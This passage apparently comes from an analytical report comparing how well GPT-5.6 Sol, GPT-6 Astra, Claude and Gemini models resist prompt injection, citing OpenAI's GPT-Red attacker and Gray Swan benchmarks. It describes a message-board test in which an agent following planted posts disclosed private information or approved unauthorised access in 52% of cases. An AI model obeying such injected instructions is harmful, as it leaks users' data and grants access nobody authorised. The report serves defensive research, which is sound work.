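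The perfect score shows that GPT-5.6 resists a varied set of human-written injections that OpenAI kept out of its training. To estimate how well people could attack GPT-5.6, OpenAI would need new contestants who could attack it directly and learn from their failures.

### Figures from newer models

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, continues the GPT-Red approach on a larger scale. The next table compares it with GPT-5.6 Sol on three tests.

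| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red's indirect injections, per attempt | 3.77% | 0.21% |
| Gray Swan's selected attacks, within 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% |
| Instructions on a message board | 52% | 0% |

Astra's failure rate was 18 times lower than Sol's on GPT-Red's injections, but only about three times lower on Gray Swan's. The different numbers of attempts explain little of this gap. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, Gray Swan's figures would imply per-attempt rates of about 2.1% for Sol and 0.6% for Astra, a 3.5-fold improvement. Astra evidently improved more against the kind of attacker OpenAI trains with than against attacks collected by an outside company. The Gray Swan test also used a version of Astra with safeguards enabled, so training may not account for all of the improvement.

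OpenAI reports the message-board test under alignment, but it is structured like an indirect injection. An agent with a browsing task finds message-board posts with instructions to disclose private information or approve unauthorised access. Sol followed the instructions 52% of the time, although it had resisted over 96% of GPT-Red's indirect injections. OpenAI designed and repeatedly revised this test to bring out bad behaviour, so the rate doesn't represent ordinary use. The result suggests that Sol's robustness depended on how the injected text reached it and whom it appeared to come from.

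Direct injections have become rare successes in OpenAI's own tests, at 0.05% for Sol and 0.01% for Astra. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) contrasts Sol's figure with the higher rates for indirect injections, which were 3.32% and 2.94% for the other two GPT-5.6 models. (OpenAI has since released a successor to Astra, which OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers.)

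In outside tests, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate in the 2025 competition, and the company reports that Claude Mythos 5 later achieved the best result yet on a Gray Swan injection benchmark. Wallace and colleagues cite Anthropic as a developer that uses reinforcement learning to reward models for resisting malicious inputs. They say the inputs in this kind of training come from human testers, language models instructed to attack, or real attacks on products. This description is too general to show which training attacker, if any, explains Claude's lead.

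Google's models have also improved. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed their selected attacks, 45% succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% against the newer Gemini 3 Pro. The competition did not include Gemini 3 Pro, so none of the attacks were written for it. This may account for part of the difference.

### Comparisons the companies have not published

Neither Google nor OpenAI reports training a production model on gradient attacks and comparing it with one trained on text attacks. Google dropped GCG because beam search found transferable injections more efficiently. That judgement concerns GCG as an attack and doesn't rule out that embedding or latent attacks would make good training data. Wallace and colleagues describe gradient-based methods as complementary to theirs but don't test the combination.

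The reports also don't compare methods at equal compute. OpenAI used as much compute on GPT-Red as on a large stage of ordinary training, and an attacker built on GPT-5.5 would probably beat most academic attackers whatever the method. A developer with limited compute can't tell from these results whether to use it on reinforcement learning, search or low-compute embedding attacks.

Usefulness is harder to judge than robustness because Wallace and colleagues give no figures for how often GPT-5.6's agents finish the user's task under attack. They do say that the model's ordinary capabilities were unaffected and that they also tested for unnecessary refusals.

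OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal so that attackers can't use it, which also prevents outside researchers from repeating the training. Gray Swan's tests provide some independent evidence about the finished models, but they can't separate the effect of GPT-Red's attacks from the effects of other changes between models.
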